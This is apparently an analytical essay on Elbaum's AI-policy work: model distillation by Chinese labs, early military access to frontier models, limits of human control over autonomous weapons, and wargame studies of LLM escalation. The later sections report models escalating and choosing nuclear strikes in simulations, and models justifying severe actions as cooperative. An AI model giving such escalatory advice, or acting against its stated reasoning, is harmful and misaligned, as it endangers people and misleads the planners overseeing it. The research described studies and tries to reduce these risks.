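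Elbaum thinks it "highly likely" that distillation explains a significant part of Chinese laboratories' progress. He infers this from the fact that China has about 15 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, compared with about three-quarters for the United States, so Chinese companies don't have enough to discover everything by trial and error. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours strong action against distillation but acknowledges that the public record doesn't yet show how central it is to any one laboratory. According to Defense One (2026), a White House memo of April 2026 accused foreign entities of large-scale distillation but named no companies.

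### Buying time for the Pentagon

Elbaum assumes the copying will continue and proposes giving the military a head start. The Pentagon would place liaison officers inside frontier AI companies to learn what a model can do months before its release. If they saw a major advance, the government would negotiate a period in which only the US military could use the model. The National Security Council would issue a special designation as legal cover for the delay, and the company would receive an "overmatch premium" for the revenue it lost. Elbaum doesn't estimate the premium, but it would probably have to be large, because the company would be holding back its best product while competitors released theirs.

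He acknowledges that a short delay may not achieve much, because a rival can send hundreds of thousands of prompts to a new model within days of its release. According to Anthropic's report, when the company released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Elbaum replies that new frontier models appear every four to six months, and that a rival needs time to train and deploy its copy after collecting the answers. Suppose a new model is ready every five months, the military has exclusive use of it for the first three, and a rival needs two months after the public release to deploy a copy. The copy is then ready in month five, just as the military receives the next model. Without the exclusive period, the copy would be ready in month two, and the rival would have an equivalent model for three months out of every five.

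The reply works only if the Pentagon can put a model to use within those few months. If it needs six months, a rival will have a copy before the Pentagon's own version is in service. Elbaum therefore devotes the second half of his plan to faster adoption. The military would train each model further on recent data from the region where the model will operate, data that a rival can't obtain by distilling the public version. It would also design whole workflows around the models instead of adding them to existing systems one at a time.

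His other condition for faster adoption is "automated safety floors" to guarantee that a frequently updated model never loses an ability it had before. This idea comes directly from his research on regression testing. Re-running tests after each update would catch many lost abilities, but it can't guarantee that there are none.

Government policy was already moving partly in this direction. On the day Elbaum's article appeared, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the memorandum orders the military and intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing rules so they can adopt advanced models quickly. The early access in the June 2 order lasts at most 30 days, much less than the months Elbaum wants.

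### Chip controls and the American lead

None of these pieces seems to have drawn a detailed published reply. Semafor's *US should prepare for possibility of losing AI race to China* (2025) summarised Elbaum's essay with Segal without disputing it. But other writers disagree with Elbaum about whether US limits on exporting advanced chips to China work.

In 2025 he and Segal judged chip controls less effective than many had expected. China had stockpiled chips, bought more through shell companies, developed its own and found ways to do more with the hardware it had. In 2026 Elbaum added that the controls can't stop a model's answers from leaving through an API. But the same article calls computing power China's "primary bottleneck". Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power, partly because of the controls, and that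 US models still have a clear overall lead.

Anthropic goes further and argues that distillation strengthens the case for controls, since large-scale copying also takes advanced chips. The company benefits from anything that holds back its competitors, but the technical point is sound, because a model that learns from another model's outputs still has to be trained. Elbaum's evidence fits the view that chip controls slow China down but aren't enough on their own. He calls them "insufficient", which is a reason to keep them and add other measures.

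His plan for shared leadership is also mostly compatible with his plan for the Pentagon. Hospitals and companies would use the best model available, while the armed forces would get early use of American ones. The plans conflict if Chinese models become clearly better, because exclusive access to the second-best model wouldn't give the Pentagon a lead. They also conflict over customers abroad, whom Elbaum and Segal wanted to attract with American models that were cheap and easy to adopt. Under the later plan, those customers would have to wait months for the biggest advances, and some might choose a Chinese model in the meantime.

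Mallaby's priorities differ from those in the Pentagon article. On the podcast he suggested that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might be stabilising, as nuclear parity was in the Cold War. He was happy for the United States to stay ahead, but he worried more about criminals and terrorists getting powerful models, and he would relax some chip controls in exchange for China's help in preventing that.

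## What does he argue about AI in weapons and military planning?

Elbaum's 2026 plan would give the Pentagon better AI sooner, but he doubts that soldiers could supervise much of it in a war. He and Jonathan Panter, a colleague at CFR, argued this in a December 2024 Foreign Affairs article, "AI Weapons and the Dangerous Illusion of Human Control". They want armed forces to build human judgement into autonomous weapons through design and testing in peacetime, then let the weapons work with little interference once fighting starts.

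### Why supervision breaks down

The argument begins with the complexity of the models. If a neural network labels a truck as a missile launcher, the operator usually can't see why, so even a well-trained operator has little basis for overruling it. Armed forces also plan to use these weapons in huge numbers. If 200 drones each proposed a target every five minutes, a single operator would get 40 proposals a minute and have a second and a half for each.

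Even with one weapon, a crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. The enemy will also jam radio links, so a drone that has to wait for approval may never receive it. Elbaum and Panter conclude that people under the stress of combat couldn't meaningfully check what the weapons recommend. In his account for the University of Virginia, Elbaum adds that believing in human control could put democracies at a disadvantage against less scrupulous enemies.

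*Hands on the Trigger*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), describes two accidents that support them, both involving the US Army's Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 Iraq war. In the first, which brought down an allied Tornado jet, the operator had less than ten seconds to act. The Army then kept its launchers on standby so that a person would have to act deliberately before any shot. In the second, an officer ordered the launchers back to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the system engaged a target automatically.

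Human intervention sometimes makes a system perform worse. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably.

Still, "impossible" is too strong for autonomous weapons in general. If planners choose a bridge as a target the day before, someone has hours to check it. A ship's crew also stays in contact with the ship's own guns. Americans for Responsible Innovation quote the weapons scholar Paul Scharre, who thinks a person could often authorise targets without much delay. Elbaum and Panter's case is strongest for large swarms, missile defence and places where the enemy jams communications.

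### What the Pentagon requires

In his November 2024 talk, Elbaum mentioned Defense Department directives "of having a human in the loop". The main one, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a human in the loop, and according to Kahn, the United States chose the wording deliberately.

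The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. The directive permits both. Most new autonomous weapons need realistic testing, and senior officials must approve them before development and again before use in the field. Some supervised systems that defend ships and bases are exempt from this approval.

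A commander can therefore satisfy the rule by deciding where, when and against what to launch a weapon, without approving each shot. This is close to what Elbaum wants. He disagrees less with the Pentagon's written policy than with people who think a person at a screen makes an autonomous weapon safe.

### Accountability and auditability

Kat Duffy, the CFR fellow who chaired the talk, raised a different reason for wanting a human in the loop. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, she said that policy people want to know who is accountable, for example who signed off on an attack that may have been a war crime. She said that when Elbaum hears "accountability", he thinks of auditability, the ability to inspect a system and find out what it did.

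Suppose a drone hits an ambulance and kills people. An audit might find that the drone's network rated the ambulance 94 percent likely to be a military truck, and that the training data contained few ambulances. Engineers could use those findings to correct the fault, but the findings wouldn't settle who should be held responsible for the deaths.

Kahn expects armed forces to hold commanders and operators responsible for such accidents, as they do when a ship runs aground. That is reasonable if the commander could have known how the drone would behave in that place, so accountability in Duffy's sense depends partly on the kind of test results and records Elbaum wants. An approval button doesn't solve the problem, because an operator with one second to press it would take the blame despite having little control.

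An audience member told Elbaum that he was putting a lot of weight on the people who prepare the training data. He agreed, but didn't think a person with only seconds to decide would understand the situation better than the machine.

### The case for a legal minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation agree with Elbaum that supervision often turns into rubber-stamping, but they want Congress to protect human supervision by law. Their proposal would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if they notified Congress, and it wouldn't apply to defences that can't wait that long.

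The group bases its five-second minimum on research into how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. With less than about three seconds, people understand very little, and their understanding improves until about seven. But the group also argues that an operator with ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot accidents, can't really overrule the machine. By that standard, five seconds is too short, and the group acknowledges that its minimum can't guarantee real oversight.

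The exceptions also remove much of the conflict with Elbaum's argument. Missile defence would be exempt, and a drone cut off by jamming would need a waiver. The rule would matter most where people have time to think, which is where his argument is weakest.

### Can testing in peacetime be enough?

Elbaum's alternative needs tests that predict how a weapon will behave in a war that hasn't started. Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in images, shows why that is difficult. Americans for Responsible Innovation report that its training images came from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and that it was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine after Russia invaded. The developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine. A weapon might fail in the same way without anyone noticing in time, because a neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

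The enemy also chooses many of the conditions. Researchers have put pieces of tape on a stop sign and made an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit. An army that captures a drone could look for tricks like this until it finds one that works every time. Even thousands of successful tests would show only that the drone works in similar conditions, and an enemy would try to create different ones.

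Someone must also write down what counts as correct behaviour. Elbaum's group had to choose a distance in metres to turn a traffic rule into logic. The laws of war forbid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage, and that rule is much harder to express as a formula.

Testing works better when the task is narrow. A ship's gun that fires only at fast objects approaching over open sea operates in a limited range of situations, and testers can cover many of them. A drone that searches a town for fighters operates in far more. Elbaum and Panter's approach is therefore convincing for the gun but not yet for the drone, unless commanders restrict where it flies, how long it flies and what it may attack. New training data for a new region would require another round of tests, which is one reason for the automated safety floors that Elbaum proposed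 in 2026.

US policy has moved away from firm limits. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to drop conditions that kept its model Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk when it refused. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, The Next Web reported, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

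Governments have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats this step as a sign of shared interests. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included such an agreement.

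### The wargame Elbaum and Panter adapted

Elbaum and Panter's second project was about LLMs that advise military planners. In one of their examples, an officer at US European Command gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. If the model recommends drastic steps too readily, it could make a crisis worse even though people make all the decisions.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had tested for this with a wargame. One LLM plays eight "nation agents", each with its own history and goals, for 14 simulated days. Every day each nation picks from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. An LLM then summarizes what happened, and the nations read the summary before their next turn. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps that calm the crisis to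 60 for nuclear escalation.

The researchers tried three opening situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI lists the five models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All of them escalated, sometimes suddenly and in no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model that hadn't been trained further on human ratings of its answers, escalated most.

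### Temperature and prompts

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could reduce this escalation. They ran the game ten times for each condition, using only the neutral opening and one small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

They first changed the temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At temperature T, the software raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "negotiate" has a probability of 70 percent and "blockade" 30 percent when T is 1, the figures become about 84 and 16 percent when T is 0.5. When T is 0.01, the model practically always writes "negotiate".

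They then returned to a temperature of 1 and tried three short additions to the instructions. One was a 50-word summary of research on escalation. The other two told the model to write private thoughts before acting, one about balancing its goals against the risk of a bad reaction and the other about ways to de-escalate.

| Change to the game | Mean escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
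| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of escalation research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Thoughts on goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Background knowledge alone made little difference. The de-escalation prompt worked best and also eliminated nuclear attacks. Without it, there were about six in the ten games, judging by the reported average of 0.08 per nation per game. But scores still rose as the games went on. The average on the last day was 11.1 with no changes, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt.

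A low temperature makes a model keep to its most likely answer, whether that answer is mild or aggressive. Mistral's most likely answers happened to be milder than its rare ones. If "blockade" had started with the 70 percent, the same setting would have produced a blockade almost every time. Elbaum and Panter cite earlier work by Benjamin Jensen and others in which models at temperature 0 still differed widely in how much they escalated.

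The result for the prompt is also less surprising than it looks, because Elbaum and Panter told the model to think about de-escalation and then measured de-escalation. They mainly found that it follows instructions, which is useful to know. But the game didn't measure whether a nation achieved its goals, so a country that gave in to every threat would have scored very well. They acknowledge this gap and write that some escalation is desirable and that the aim should be advice that fits the user's needs. An officer who wanted aggressive options could presumably get them with an equally short prompt.

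They defend using only one model by saying it made for a "hard test". They expected a small model with little safety training to escalate more than larger ones, so a method that restrained it should also work on better models. The behaviour of GPT-4-Base partly supports this. But they didn't run a larger model for comparison, and their reasoning assumes that more capable models are easier to restrain.

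### What newer models do

Wargames played by AI models give reason to doubt that assumption. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. None of them chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing.

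GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole gap. Elbaum and Panter are right that what a model reads can change its behaviour a great deal, but a planner who can choose the model's instructions still can't choose the deadline in a real crisis.

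The 95% figure in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) counts alerts and threats, not attacks. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) cautions against applying Payne's results to the real world, because his scenarios were extreme, and regimes in them often faced annihilation.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closest to testing short prompts on newer models. Nine models advised a country that could destroy a defenceless rival. In a version where the country was already winning and had no need to attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs. The rate rose to 93 percent when Touchent told it to do all its reasoning in English, and was 37 percent with Japanese.

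An instruction to think things through can therefore increase escalation as well as reduce it. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language, and four of those did so at least 83 percent of the time. Touchent designed the game so that launching guaranteed victory. He didn't try a direct request to de-escalate, which might have worked better than changing the language.

In more ordinary scenarios, newer models are much more restrained. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, asking each version of a question five times. In crises, every model selected the use of nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. Threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. The benchmark comes from a Washington think tank and Scale AI, which sells a language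 model for national-security work. In *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions.

All of these runs used a temperature of 1, and the five answers to a crisis question agreed only 43 percent of the time. A lower temperature would probably make the answers more consistent, but not always safer. Most of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came on questions where it gave a non-nuclear answer in another run, so a lower temperature could remove many of them and make others appear in every run. Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also chose nuclear use most often, so a lower temperature would probably change its answers less.

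Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) found a rise similar to the one during Elbaum and Panter's games. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, they gave six models and groups of business students the same crisis exercises. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, while explaining them mostly in terms of stability and cooperation. The students' choices also became more severe, so the exercises may account for part of the increase. But the models' explanations are a reason not to assume that a model that writes about de-escalation will act on it.

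None of these four studies repeated Elbaum and Panter's prompts or varied the temperature. They support the finding that small changes to a prompt can matter, but not the expectation that simple methods will restrain stronger models at least as well.

### How much assurance planning needs

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are "premature", partly because they consider adoption inevitable. Officers are already experimenting with them. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played against ChatGPT, which acted as Russia and was prompted to weigh its goals against the risk of escalation.

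Others want much stronger evidence first. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame run with language models should inform military planning without a safety case, a documented argument that others can check. One of his concerns is that the model that decides what happened in a game can itself drive the escalation. Elbaum and Panter's game also used an LLM to describe each day's events, so some of the rise in their scores may have come from those summaries. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear powers, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation.

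Matlin's demand is close to Elbaum's standard for weapons. He told the CFR audience that people should make sure a system is correct before anyone deploys it. He and Panter demand much less for planning, although they expect strategic advice from AI to carry more weight as the technology improves. Some of the difference is justified because a human adviser can reject bad advice, a safeguard that a weapon acting in seconds doesn't have. But a tired staff officer with a deadline can approve whatever the machine suggests, and ten runs of one small model don't test whether that happens.
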